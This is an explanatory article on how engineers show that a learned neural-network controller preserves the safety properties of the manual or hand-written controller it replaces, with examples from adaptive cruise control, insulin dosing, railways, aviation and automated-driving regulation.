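# Preserving safety properties when an AI-based controller replaces a manual one

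## Controllers, plants and safety properties

A controller is whatever determines what a machine does next, such as how hard a car brakes, how much insulin a pump delivers, or how far a valve opens. For most of the history of engineering, the controller has been either a person or a control law, meaning a formula or set of rules written by an engineer. Companies and researchers now increasingly use a learned component instead, usually a neural network. The rest of the machine often stays the same, and so do the ways it can hurt someone. Engineers who replace the controller therefore have to show that whatever kept the machine safe before still does, or that something else now keeps it safe.

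### The closed loop

Adaptive cruise control holds a set speed on an empty road and keeps its distance from any car ahead. In the version that *Run-Time Safety Monitoring of Neural-Network-Enabled Dynamical Systems* (2021) describes, a radar measures the gap to the lead car, and the controller turns that gap, the relative speed of the two cars and a few other values into an acceleration command. The command changes the car's speed, which changes the gap, and the controller uses the radar's new measurement to compute the next command. The plant is the physical process under control, here the car and the road around it. The controller and the plant form a closed loop.

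Researchers use one small version of this loop as a standard test problem. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, a paper on software that verifies such systems, write it out in full. Six numbers describe the state: the position, speed and acceleration of each car. The lead car starts between 79 and 100 metres ahead at about 32 metres per second and brakes. The following car starts at about 30 metres per second, and every tenth of a second its controller issues a command $u$. Its actual acceleration $a$ then changes at the rate

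$$\dot a = -2a + 2u - 0.0001\,v^2$$

where $v$ is its speed and the last term is drag. The first two terms mean that the real acceleration approaches the commanded one with a lag of about half a second. That lag belongs to the plant. A new controller cannot remove it and has to brake early enough to allow for it, which is one reason why engineers judge a controller inside its loop and not by its outputs alone. *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) puts the usual question this way: in all possible environments, do plant and controller together behave as desired?

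The car moves continuously while the controller computes in steps. Many cruise controllers also switch between modes. *NNV* (2020), which presents a verification tool of the same name, describes a speed mode, in which the car travels at the driver's set speed, and a spacing mode, in which it keeps a safe distance. A system that combines discrete decisions with continuous motion is called a hybrid system. Logicians write such systems as hybrid programs, from which they can derive a control envelope, the set of actions proven safe in each state.

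### Manual controllers

A driver who watches the brake lights ahead and eases off the accelerator is a controller whose eyes are the sensors and whose foot produces the output. Nobody has written down the driver's control law, so anyone who wants to know it has to observe the driver or ask them.

Hand-written control laws, by contrast, can be read directly, and the simplest are plain rules. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, a review of machines that keep a patient's blood pressure up with drugs, describes an early one that started an infusion of 100 micrograms a minute when pressure fell below the patient's baseline and stopped it when pressure rose above. It kept 94.6% of measurements within 20% of the target, though the pressure oscillated, as it tends to under any on–off rule. Later designs set the infusion rate to (10 − error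 in per cent) × 3 millilitres an hour, with a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 60, so the highest rate the machine can command is written into the rule. A patient exactly on target gets 30, one who is 10% below gets 60, and one who is 10% above gets nothing.

The most common law in industry is the proportional–integral–derivative controller, or PID. It works on the error $e$, the difference between the value wanted and the value measured:

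$$u = K_P\,e + K_I \int e\,dt + K_D\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

In the car, $e$ could be the actual gap minus the desired gap. The first term then brakes in proportion to the present shortfall, the second builds up while a shortfall persists, and the third responds to how fast the gap is closing. Schöning, Riechmann and Pfisterer (2022), in *AI for Closed-Loop Control Systems*, say this type of controller is popular because most engineers understand how to vary the three constants. They add that it performs poorly on nonlinear processes, in which the same change of command has different effects in different states.

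At each cycle, model predictive control uses a model of the plant to predict its behavior some way ahead. It searches for the sequence of commands with the best predicted result within stated limits, then applies only the first command. The limits are explicit, but the controller has to contain the model and repeat the search every cycle.

### Learned controllers

The network in the cruise-control problem has five inputs: the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. Its first layer has 20 units. Each unit multiplies the inputs by its own weights, sums the results, adds an offset, and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The 20 outputs feed the next layer of 20 units, and after five such layers a final weighted sum gives the acceleration command. The same readings always give the same command. The controller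 has roughly 1,800 weights and offsets. An engineer can print them all, but unlike $K_D$, none has a meaning that can be stated on its own.

Training sets the network's weights, commonly in one of two ways. In imitation, engineers collect pairs of readings and actions from the old controller, whether a person or hand-written software, and adjust the weights until the network's output is close to the recorded action. In reinforcement learning, the network acts in a simulator without being given the right actions. Engineers write a rule that scores what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total score.

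A controller that imitates another can be compared with it directly. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews trials that include AIDANET, an insulin-dosing system for type 1 diabetes whose developers replaced model predictive control with a very small network. In a retrospective comparison, 99% of the network's small doses differed from the original algorithm's by less than 0.0317 units, and none differed while the patient's glucose was below 70 mg/dL, where extra insulin does most harm. This evidence is reassuring but incomplete, because the other 1% of doses differed by more, and insulin acts for hours, so too large a dose given at a normal glucose level can still cause low glucose later.

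With reinforcement learning, there may be no original controller to compare the network against, and what the network learns depends on the score and the simulator. Any trained network also depends on how well the model used in training matches the real plant. The network in *NNV* was trained on a linear model of the cars. For a lead car starting at 29 to 30 metres per second, the tool found the loop safe with that model but unsafe with a nonlinear one.

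An AI component can leave some or all of the conventional controller in place. Schöning and colleagues also discuss networks that only retune a PID controller's constants, or that add a correction within fixed bounds to a conventional controller's output. Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Architectural Shift from Traditional to AI-Enabled Simulink Controllers*, give the example of an electric motor, where a learned block replaces the hand-written law for the motor's current and the structure around it stays unchanged. They also count fuzzy-logic controllers as AI-enabled, although engineers often write the rules of those by hand, so a controller they call AI-enabled may have no learned parts.

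### Why organisations make the swap

One motive for replacing a controller with a neural network is to save memory and computing power. AIDANET's network needs 11 kilobytes of storage, compared with about 3,500 for the previous version of the system, and the aim was to run on existing hardware, according to *Miniaturized Neural Networks for Deploying Fully Closed Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025). In an earlier trial, reported in the University of Virginia's *Adding AI to Artificial Pancreas Enhances Efficiency, Study Finds* (2024), fifteen adults spent 20 hours on a neural controller and 20 hours on the advanced system it was meant to replace. Their glucose was in the target range 86% of the time with the network and 87% without it, and the network needed a sixth of the computation. For the same reason, engineers compressed the large decision tables of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance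 system for unmanned aircraft, into neural networks.

In other cases, the motive for replacing manual control is to reduce running costs and save operators' time. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several reinforcement-learning agents now control the unit that strips acid gases out of natural gas. Automation World's *Yokogawa Implements Multiple AI Agents at Gas Plant for Autonomous Control* explains that the agents took over parts of the process that had needed manual operation because existing methods could not easily automate them. The manual controller was therefore largely a person. Yokogawa, which supplied the agents, trained them in a simulator of the plant, evaluated them, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the existing production control system so that the plant's own safety functions would still apply. Yokogawa (2025) reports that the plant initially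 used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and around 5% less power, and that the process was steadier and needed far less intervention by operators. These early figures come from the supplier and measure efficiency and stability, not how often the plant came near a dangerous state.

### Hazards, safety properties and operating conditions

A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. Driving at 30 metres per second five metres behind another car is a hazard even if no crash follows. A safety property states that the system never reaches some bad state. For two cars, the obvious safety property is that they never touch.

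Engineers usually work with a stricter property. In the cruise-control problem, a state is unsafe if the gap is below 10 + 1.4 × the following car's speed, which is 52 metres at 30 metres per second. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) instead requires the gap to be above zero and large enough for emergency braking to prevent a collision. Two cars travelling 40 metres apart at a steady 30 metres per second are unsafe under the first definition and safe under the second. So the claim that a new controller is as safe as the old one is ambiguous unless it specifies the safety property.

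It also needs a set of operating conditions, the situations for which designers built the system and argue that it is safe. These cover types of road, speeds, weather, the quality of the sensor readings and what other drivers may do. In the test problem they are very narrow. The starting speeds vary by only 0.2 metres per second, the lead car brakes in one fixed way, and the test ends after five seconds. The time limit matters because a controller that ignored the lead car and simply held the following car's speed would pass. Calculated from the equations, the gap after five seconds would still be about 67 metres even from the least favourable start, above the 52 required. The gap would become too small shortly before seven seconds.

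A controller with no fault can still fail outside its operating conditions. The on–off blood-pressure rule was unchanged, but its use had to stop in 7 of 60 patients because the monitoring failed, mostly when shivering made the pressure readings unreliable.

### Safety and liveness

Some requirements on a controller, such as "the car eventually arrives", are liveness properties. Computer scientists distinguish these from safety properties because the two need different proofs. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave the definitions now in general use. It treats a run of a system as an endless sequence of states and a property as a set of such runs. A run that breaks a safety property does so at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can change that. For example, a run breaks the property "the cars never touch" as soon as they touch. A liveness property can still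 be satisfied from any point in a run, because however long the car has stood still, it could still set off and arrive. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property.

Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. "The car arrives within an hour" is a safety property under these definitions, because if the car hasn't arrived when the hour is up, the requirement has definitely failed and nothing later can change that. Akinwande and colleagues require their systems to avoid unsafe states and to reach a goal within a fixed number of steps, so both requirements are safety properties. In their cruise-control problem, every state counts as the goal, so a car that braked firmly to a halt would satisfy both requirements.

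To prove safety, engineers look for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start, that every control cycle preserves, and that rules out the bad state. To prove liveness, they look for a quantity that keeps shrinking but cannot shrink forever, such as the number of whole kilometres left to drive.

This is why replacing a controller affects the two differently. Suppose engineers have proved which actions are safe in each state. A new controller that picks only from those actions cannot break the safety property, even if nobody understands how it picks. Arrival is not guaranteed in the same way. Braking is nearly always among the safe actions, so a controller that only brakes can satisfy the safety property without ever arriving. The old controller arrived because of which safe actions it chose, and the new one may choose differently. In a medical device, failing to act can itself be dangerous.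 An insulin controller that delivers nothing will never cause an overdose, but a person with type 1 diabetes cannot survive without insulin. Designers deal with this by adding a second safety property, an upper limit on glucose, which a controller that withholds insulin would break.

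## What it means for a replacement to preserve safety

Engineers and regulators can mean four things when they say that a new controller is as safe as the old one. They can mean that it behaves exactly as the old one did (equivalence), that it does only what a system with a safety proof could also do (refinement), that it keeps every safety property on an agreed list even if it behaves differently (property preservation), or that it causes no more harm on average (statistical comparison). A new controller can pass one of these tests and fail another.

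### Four notions of preservation

Suppose a hand-written cruise controller brakes at 2 metres per second squared when the gap is 60 metres and shrinking by 5 metres a second. An equivalent network brakes at exactly the same rate in that state and matches the old controller in every other state. The closed loop then has the same runs as before, so everything engineers knew about it remains true. Trained networks are rarely equivalent in this sense, and even AIDANET's insulin network is only close to it.

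When the old controller is a person, equivalence is hard even to state, because the same driver brakes differently on different days. *Practical verification of decision-making in agent-based autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2014) studies software that takes over decisions from a pilot or operator. One question it addresses is whether the software would decide as the person would, given the same sensor information.

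*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026), a paper on changing a system without redoing its whole safety proof, defines one system as refining another if, from any given start, it can reach only states that the other could also reach. Two systems are equivalent if each refines the other. If a hand-written law gives a single command in each state, a new controller can refine it only by copying it. Engineers therefore usually compare the network with a more permissive control envelope, which allows a range of commands. In the state above, the envelope might allow any braking between 2 and 8 metres per second squared, so the proof would already cover a network that brakes at 3.1 there.

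If the permissive system never reaches some bad state, a system that refines it never does either, even if nobody thought to list that state. A proof that the permissive system *can* reach a good state does not carry over to the system that refines it, because the new controller may exclude the run that reached it.

Under property preservation, engineers list the safety properties and show that the new closed loop satisfies each one. The rest of its behaviour can change, so the new controller may brake later and harder than the old one, or choose another lane. This freedom is valuable because a learned controller that had to act like its predecessor could seldom improve on it. However, the method does not guarantee any safety property that engineers leave off the list.

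A statistical comparison measures harm. If accidents of type $i$ happen $r_i$ times per million kilometres and each does harm of severity $w_i$, the total is

$$R = \sum_i r_i\,w_i$$

"No worse than before" means $R_{\text{new}} \le R_{\text{old}}$. Positive risk balance means that the new total is strictly lower. According to *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020), people typically state positive risk balance as a lower fatality rate than comparable human-driven vehicles have, though a fuller version would count injuries and perhaps property damage. A controller that sometimes crashes can meet this criterion if it does less harm in total than the old one.

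### Three hard cases

A car hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a robotaxi, a taxi with no human driver. The robotaxi braked hard, struck the pedestrian and stopped. It then lost track of the person and pulled over, dragging them underneath. Koopman and Widen (2024) include this in a list of real incidents in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, and they grant that human drivers make all the types of mistake on the list. But suppose that no human driver had ever done this, and that robotaxis had fewer accidents overall. Robotaxis would then pass the statistical comparison but fail both equivalence and refinement of the human driver, because they do something the old controller never did. They would break a listed property only if someone had written "the car does not move off until it has located anyone it has struck". A control envelope would not help if its proof covered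 only the gap to the car ahead.

The old controller may have been unsafe in rare states. For example, a cruise law might brake too late when the lead car stops abruptly in a tight bend, and an equivalent network would have to brake too late there as well. A refinement proof needs a safe system to start from, so engineers have to correct the law for those states first. With a list of properties, they must decide whether the new controller has to keep a safe distance everywhere or only where the old one did. Requiring it everywhere goes beyond preservation in the strict sense, but it avoids carrying a known fault into the new design. In a statistical comparison, the old controller's rare crashes are part of the baseline, so the new controller could match that baseline while crashing in states where the old one was safe.

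A third difficulty is that a car that never moves can count as safe. Like the controller that only brakes, it keeps the cars from touching. It also refines any control envelope that always allows the car to stay put, though it is not equivalent to a car that drives. Its accident rate per hour may be close to zero. If nothing hits it, its rate per kilometre is undefined, because it has had zero accidents over zero kilometres.

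Something similar has happened on real roads. Emergency services in San Francisco reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later reached 74. Koopman and Widen explain that the car has often stopped itself, without crashing, in a situation it could not handle safely. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents harmed anyone, but they delayed emergency responders. One remedy Koopman and Widen suggest is a rule that a car must leave the travel lanes when a fire engine with its siren on is nearby, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. If the rule includes a time limit, it is a safety property, and a car that stays stopped in its lane past that limit violates it.

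### Comparison with a human driver

Regulators of automated driving and railways commonly compare automated systems with human performance. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) found this comparison in UN, EU, German and British rules. The UN and EU rules call a risk unreasonable if it is higher than with "a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle". The German rules are less consistent, since one clause implies that automated vehicles must be statistically as good as human drivers, while another calls for tests that can show they are better.

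In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the regulations require a system to match or exceed a competent human driver. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft UN Regulation on 30 July, and it will count as adopted six months later unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object. Proposed wording for UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes the competent and careful driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it.

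Whether an automated vehicle preserves safety depends heavily on which human driver serves as the baseline. Britain's Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, considered three standards: a competent and careful driver, a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, and the average driver. The UK Government's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on draft safety principles, proposes the careful and competent driver because the average includes people who are drunk, distracted or otherwise impaired. In effect, this removes the old controller's known unsafe states from the baseline. According to BIBA (2026), an association of insurance brokers, the principles should go before Parliament in 2027.

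The British draft sets a standard by comparison with human drivers but gives no numerical target. British deployments will be too small for some time to give statistically significant results, and collision figures are available only after the vehicles are on the road. Before approval, assessors would therefore look mostly at behaviours such as anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules, rather than at accident statistics.

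In *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), Britain's Office of Rail and Road expects a driverless railway as a whole to be "at least as good as" one with human drivers and signallers. It expects the same of each function that a technical system takes over from a person. Under the second requirement, better braking could not make up for worse door supervision.

Koopman and Widen object to relying on net risk mainly because a total can hide who bears the risk. They imagine that automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people had died each year, including 15 pedestrians, 50 would now die, including 30 pedestrians. Risk can also fall unevenly by location. Of the fire department's 74 reports, 11 came from in or around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

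One reply is to make the comparison separately for each group. The British draft would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The consultation also cites figures from Waymo, a US robotaxi operator, whose cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than human drivers did. These results come from one operator in one country, but they show that companies can measure risk by group and that the pedestrian example need not come true.

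The reply works only for groups that someone counts and that are large enough for meaningful figures. Firefighters working at crash scenes, another of Koopman and Widen's examples, are too few for this. Koopman and Widen would rather define safety as a set of constraints, with a limit on total risk as only one of them. That brings back the problem of the list, because someone has to think of each constraint.

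ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a technical specification for automated driving, also lists a quantitative risk balance among several example methods for deciding what risk is acceptable.

### The preservation argument in five premises

A statistical comparison needs data from use, or a simulator good enough to replace it. An argument that engineers can complete before the new controller goes into service usually combines a list of properties with refinement of a control envelope. It has five premises:

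1. The listed properties cover what the old controller kept safe.
2. Engineers have found everything that the change affects.
3. The model covers the real plant and its surroundings.
4. Every action of the new controller is one that the proof permits.
5. The controller that runs is the one that engineers checked, and the assumptions still hold in use.

The argument begins with a proof that every action in the envelope is safe. If the network always stays inside the envelope, the modelled loop never reaches a listed bad state. If the model also covers reality, and the real machine runs the checked controller under the assumed conditions, the machine never reaches one either. Designers of a new machine would need all of this too. The old controller matters because of the first two premises, that the list contains what it protected against and that removing it has not disabled some other safeguard.

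A list of safety properties can easily miss what a person did without being told to. The Office of Rail and Road points out that drivers also deal indirectly with things such as track defects, severe weather and passenger behaviour. A driverless train could provably satisfy every listed property and still run over a damaged rail that a driver would have noticed and reported. IEC's *Railway applications* (2009), a standard for driverless urban trains, exists partly to fill such gaps with safety requirements that compensate for the absence of a driver. The list also needs deadlines for moving where standing still is dangerous. Otherwise, a car that never moves could satisfy all five premises.

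Other safeguards may have depended on the old controller. A warning buzzer in a train's cab protects nobody once the cab is empty. Automatic train protection, an independent system that stops a train from going too fast, works whether a person or a machine is driving. Europe's Rail's *D8.3 Safety analysis for ATO functions* (2026) describes how engineers working on automatic train operation identified the existing safeguards, designed for fully manual trains, and assessed how effective each would be without a driver. If engineers miss one, the railway as a whole may become less safe even if the new controller does everything its own proof requires.

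A safety proof may not hold for the real system if the model it relies on leaves out something real. For example, the cruise-control network was safe with a linear model of the cars but unsafe with a nonlinear one. On public roads, the omissions can be much stranger. Koopman and Widen describe a perception system that was trained on too few examples of people in yellow clothing and might fail to recognise a construction worker as a person. Dennis and colleagues warn that assumptions about the world can be so deeply embedded in a model that even the people who built it may not be aware of them. They therefore prove the narrower claim that the software never deliberately chooses an option it believes to be unsafe. This guarantee covers only the software's decisions, so it would still hold if a faulty sensor led the software to believe that an occupied road was clear.

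The fourth premise must hold in every case, because a single exception can matter. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle 76 metres away needs 30² / (2 × 6) = 75 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the controller waits a tenth of a second before braking, the car covers 3 metres and has only 73 left, so at that braking rate no later decision can prevent the collision. An action outside the envelope does not always lead to a collision, since the envelope may be more cautious than necessary, but the proof no longer covers what follows. Testing a large number of states does not establish the premise. Even 100 values for each of the cruise-control network's five inputs give ten billion combinations.

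Finally, the check can go out of date. A supplier may retrain the network or round its weights to fit a smaller chip, after which the proof no longer applies to the controller in the car. Conditions can also change to ones the check did not cover, such as heavy rain on a day with a sunny forecast. With a manual controller, the human was often responsible for staying within the operating conditions, just as pilots are supposed to stay out of extreme weather. Koopman and Widen argue that without the human, the machine must recognise when it has left the conditions it was built for and respond in an acceptably safe way. The British draft principles similarly require a vehicle to recognise its limits and have a strategy for when it may exceed them.

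## Finding out what the old controller did for safety

The first premise of the preservation argument is that the listed properties cover what the old controller kept safe. To write that list, engineers have to know what the old controller did, which is often undocumented. In a hand-written controller, much of the protection comes from small components around the control law, and the engineers who added them may not have recorded why. A human operator takes many precautions from habit or experience and may not think to mention them.

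### Limits around a hand-written law

Engineers often build controllers as diagrams in Simulink, a modelling program in which each block performs one operation on a signal. A saturation block clips a command to a fixed range. If the control law computes $u$ and the range runs from $u_{\min}$ to $u_{\max}$, the block outputs

$$\min(u_{\max},\ \max(u_{\min},\ u))$$

The floor of 0 and ceiling of 60 in the blood-pressure rule worked this way.

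A rate limiter restricts how fast a command can change. Suppose a cruise controller issues a command every tenth of a second, and its rate limiter lets the commanded acceleration change by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. The command can then change by at most 0.5 metres per second squared per cycle, so going from no braking to braking at 3 metres per second squared takes six cycles, or 0.6 seconds. The limiter might be there to spare passengers a jolt, keep the tyres from losing grip or reduce brake wear, but it also delays emergency braking. An engineer who finds the limiter without an explanation can't tell whether the new controller needs the same limit, a looser one or none.

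A network trained to imitate the old controller can lose the limits that the saturation block placed on commands. If engineers record the control law's output before the block and then remove the block along with the law, the network learns from commands that the block would have limited before they reached the machine. Recording after the block keeps every training example within the limits, but the network may still exceed them in states unlike those examples.

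An interlock prevents a dangerous action unless some condition holds, whatever the controller commands. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients fatal overdoses in the 1980s, shows what can happen when designers leave interlocks out. The older Therac-20 used independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks for jobs that the Therac-25 left to software, according to the engineering magazine Create Digital. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reports that the Therac-20 had the same software error that was behind deaths in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20's safety record was therefore evidence about its software and interlocks together, and little evidence about the software alone. After the accidents, the manufacturer announced a circuit, independent of the software, that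 would halt the beam after a single pulse if it detected an unsafe level of radiation (Leveson and Turner, 1993).

An engineer who replaces a control law with a neural network can lose a safeguard in the same way, although neither machine had a learned controller. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody accidentally undoes those decisions in a later modification.

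### How often the limits disappear

In 2026, Yusuf and Gaaloul looked for such limits in 62 Simulink models from open repositories, research benchmarks and verification competitions. Half had traditional controllers and half had AI-enabled ones. They extracted every block in each controller, leaving out the plant, and sorted the blocks into categories. One category contains saturation blocks, rate limiters and similar components. At least one block from that category appeared in 10 of the 31 traditional controllers (32.3%) and 4 of the 31 AI-enabled ones (12.9%). None of the 23 reinforcement-learning controllers had one.

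Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that designers of AI-enabled controllers handle limits during training, so an engineer reviewing the finished model cannot see them. In reinforcement learning, for example, designers can penalize the network for issuing too large a command. This penalty is weaker than a saturation block. A block with a ceiling of 3 prevents a command of 4 for any sensor reading, whereas a penalty only makes such a command less likely in states similar to those met in training.

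The figures are weaker evidence of a general trend than they look. The whole gap comes from the 23 reinforcement-learning models, which share one standard scaffold and are nearly identical in composition, so they are closer to one design counted 23 times. Of the other eight AI-enabled controllers, four had a limiting block, a higher share than in the traditional group. In the traditional group, 8 of the 10 controllers with such a block were PID controllers. None of the six traditional controllers that used model predictive control had one, but that method searches for commands within stated limits, so a controller without the block may still enforce limits. The category also includes blocks that model friction and have no protective function.

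Limits may also lie outside the part of the model that the researchers counted. An earlier study, *Architectural Transformations and Emerging Verification Demands in AI-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2025), compared eight systems, each with a traditional and a reinforcement-learning controller. It counted blocks across whole models and found this category at comparable levels in both versions. That doesn't show whether the protection survived, because a saturation block in the model of a car may only represent the most its brakes can do. Engineers have to trace each limit in the old controller and find out what, if anything, now enforces it.

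Looking at a controller's diagram may not be enough to tell what protections it has. In the 2026 study, 13 practitioners viewed screenshots of 12 of the models and rated how essential each group of blocks was, from 1 to 5. They gave limiting blocks an average of 2.5 in traditional controllers and 3.1 in AI-enabled ones, although these blocks are more common in traditional controllers. The survey's one reinforcement-learning model, a fuel controller, scored 3.2 for limiting blocks although it had none. Yusuf and Gaaloul suspect that participants mistook blocks that reshape a signal for blocks that limit it. The sample was small and the participants could not open the models, but a safety reviewer who made the same mistake would credit the new controller with a protection it lacks.

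The old controller's written requirements can mislead too, because it may not have met them. In the 2025 study, Yusuf and Gaaloul applied falsification to a fuel controller, a wind turbine and a steam condenser. Falsification is a guided search, by simulation, for a run that breaks a requirement. The traditional controllers broke at least seven of the eight requirements. The search found fewer violations with the learned controllers, but it took much longer, averaging about 74 seconds on the steam condenser against 0.2 seconds for the traditional version. The learned controllers may have been safer, or their violations may just have been harder to find.

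### Turning an operator's duties into requirements

When the old controller is a person, no diagram shows what they did for safety. In a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) studied what a machine would have to do to replace one of an aircraft's two pilots. One pilot flies while the other watches the instruments, talks to air traffic control and assists, and the two can swap roles.

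The researchers began with a task analysis. They interviewed a pilot with experience of two-pilot corporate jets and went through cruise, approach and an emergency landing step by step. For each of the smallest tasks, they noted what triggers it, what information the pilot needs, what the pilot does and what should result. They covered only these three situations because a cockpit involves so many operations, some of them undocumented.

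They then rewrote tasks as sentences that combine a condition with a constraint on some property of the system. For example, a pilot judges whether an approach to the runway is stable. The rewritten task defines an approach as stable if the aircraft is configured for landing, its speed is between a reference speed and 20 knots above it, its sink rate is at most 1,000 feet per minute, and it meets some further conditions. If any condition fails, the machine must determine that the landing cannot continue. Engineers can test a sentence like this against a simulated flight, which they can't do with "the pilot judges the approach".

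Official operating rules provide some of the numbers. US rules require an aircraft over a congested area to stay at least 1,000 feet above the highest obstacle within 2,000 feet. Alves and colleagues turn this into a requirement that the monitoring pilot's replacement alert the crew when the aircraft is at or below that height. They also cite Webster and colleagues, who checked a program against the British rules of flight.

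A precisely worded requirement can still depend on an unstated judgement. One of the report's examples specifies what the machine should do "when the conditions to deploy speed brakes are true" (speed brakes are surfaces that increase drag). Nobody can check this requirement until someone has learned those conditions from pilots and manuals.

Once the duties are written down, engineers can check decision-making software against them. Dennis and colleagues do this for software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, goals and plans. A belief here is a statement stored in the program, such as "the road ahead is clear". In many of their cases the underlying control system is already trusted, so they focus on whether the agent makes the decisions people would expect from the operator.

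They first work out which pieces of information can reach the agent. A model checker, a tool that explores every possible run of a program, then tries all the combinations. Ten yes-or-no inputs, for instance, give 1,024 combinations at each step. Written as formulas, the usual safety property and the narrower one they prove are

$$\Box\,\neg\mathit{bad} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Box\,B_{\text{agent}}\,\neg\mathit{bad}$$

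where $\Box$ means "at all future moments" and $B_{\text{agent}}$ means "the agent believes that". The second can be checked without a model of the outside world. Dennis and colleagues applied the method to search and rescue, satellites and adaptive cruise control.

The method requires a program whose beliefs and plans engineers can read, so it can't be used on a neural network alone. It also compares the agent with written expectations rather than with the operator, so the agent can pass even if it lacks a protective habit that the operator had but nobody wrote down.

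### Duties that are hard to write down

Some of what an operator notices is hard to specify in advance. Alves and colleagues give the example of a steady fall in airspeed, which can mean that ice is forming on the wings. The size of the fall that matters depends on the type and size of the aircraft, and a pilot who knows the aircraft well may recognise it long before any alarm. In a propeller aircraft, falling engine speed together with unusual noise and vibration can mean ice in the carburettor. Engineers can write a rule for such a sign once a pilot has described it, but it is harder to account for signs that no pilot has thought to describe or has yet encountered.

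Operators also protect people by breaking rules. US flight rules let the pilot in command deviate from any rule as far as an emergency requires. To give a machine the same freedom, engineers would have to list and prioritise the right actions for every emergency. Alves and colleagues suggest training the machine on reports of past deviations, but warn that such systems learn only the emergency procedures in their training data. A person may do better in a new emergency by reasoning about how the aircraft works.

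Another of the pilots' duties is to take over when the autopilot disconnects, but the documents record this only as an assumption. A conventional autopilot disconnects in situations beyond its certified capability, such as when too many sensor readings are inconsistent, and its safety assessment largely assumes that handing control to the pilots is safe. That assumption no longer holds if a machine replaces the pilots, unless the operator keeps them as a fallback. In 1989, the pilots of United flight 232 lost all hydraulic power and steered by varying engine thrust. Alves and colleagues think an adaptive controller could do the same, but that nobody could certify it as safe. They would still want the machine to keep trying, and would relax the certification requirements for such cases.

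Still, engineers should not assume that operators always performed these duties. Several accidents have happened because operators failed to monitor and cross-check their instruments. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The recommended response was to hold pitch and thrust constant, but the aircraft crashed. Alves and colleagues argue that a machine could have compared the readings with other data and identified the more reliable ones. A useful record of the old controller therefore includes how reliably the operator performed each duty, so that engineers do not compare the machine with an ideal operator.

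### A hazard analysis of the command "brake"

Interviews uncover what operators remember to mention. Engineers can also use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm. Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) summarise its four steps in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*. First, analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. Second, they draw the control structure, which shows who commands what and what feedback comes back. Third, they ask how each command could be unsafe. Fourth, they work out why a controller might issue it that way.

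The method suits this problem because it does not depend on finding a broken part. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) points out that systems containing AI can create risk even when every component behaves as intended.

In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) analyze the wheel brakes of an aircraft, which both an automatic unit and the flight crew can operate. They assign responsibilities to each controller, then identify the information it needs to carry them out and the feedback that provides that information. For example, to pulse the brakes in a skid, the unit must detect the skid, which it can do from the wheel speeds. This step is especially useful when a machine replaces a person, because much of the feedback a person uses isn't shown on any diagram. For instance, a driver feels a skid through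 the seat, hears a siren and glances in the mirror.

A command can be unsafe in four ways. In the handbook's example, the automatic unit might fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, brake too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxi speed. The entry for late braking leaves the number of seconds to be determined. STPA can show that a time limit is needed, but engineers have to calculate the limit from the plant.

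The same four questions apply to a car. Suppose the cruise-control network takes over all of a driver's braking on a motorway. Its five inputs cover only the driver's settings, the car's own speed and the lead car.

| How "brake" is unsafe | Driver | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when the gap is closing | May be looking elsewhere, but can respond to brake lights several cars ahead | Does not brake if the radar loses the lead car in a bend; has no input for traffic beyond that car |
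| Given wrongly on a clear road | May mistake a shadow for an obstacle, but can check the mirror before braking hard | May brake for a false radar echo; has no input for the car behind |
| Given too late | Covers 45 metres at 30 metres per second if it takes 1.5 seconds to react | Issues a command every 3 metres at that speed, but may have learned to start braking late |
| Stopped too soon | May release the pedal after misjudging the lead car's speed | May stop braking when the radar switches to a more distant car |

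The network has an advantage in the third row because it is never distracted, but engineers still have to check when it starts to brake. In the first two rows, the driver can use information the network doesn't receive, and more training on the same five inputs would not supply it.

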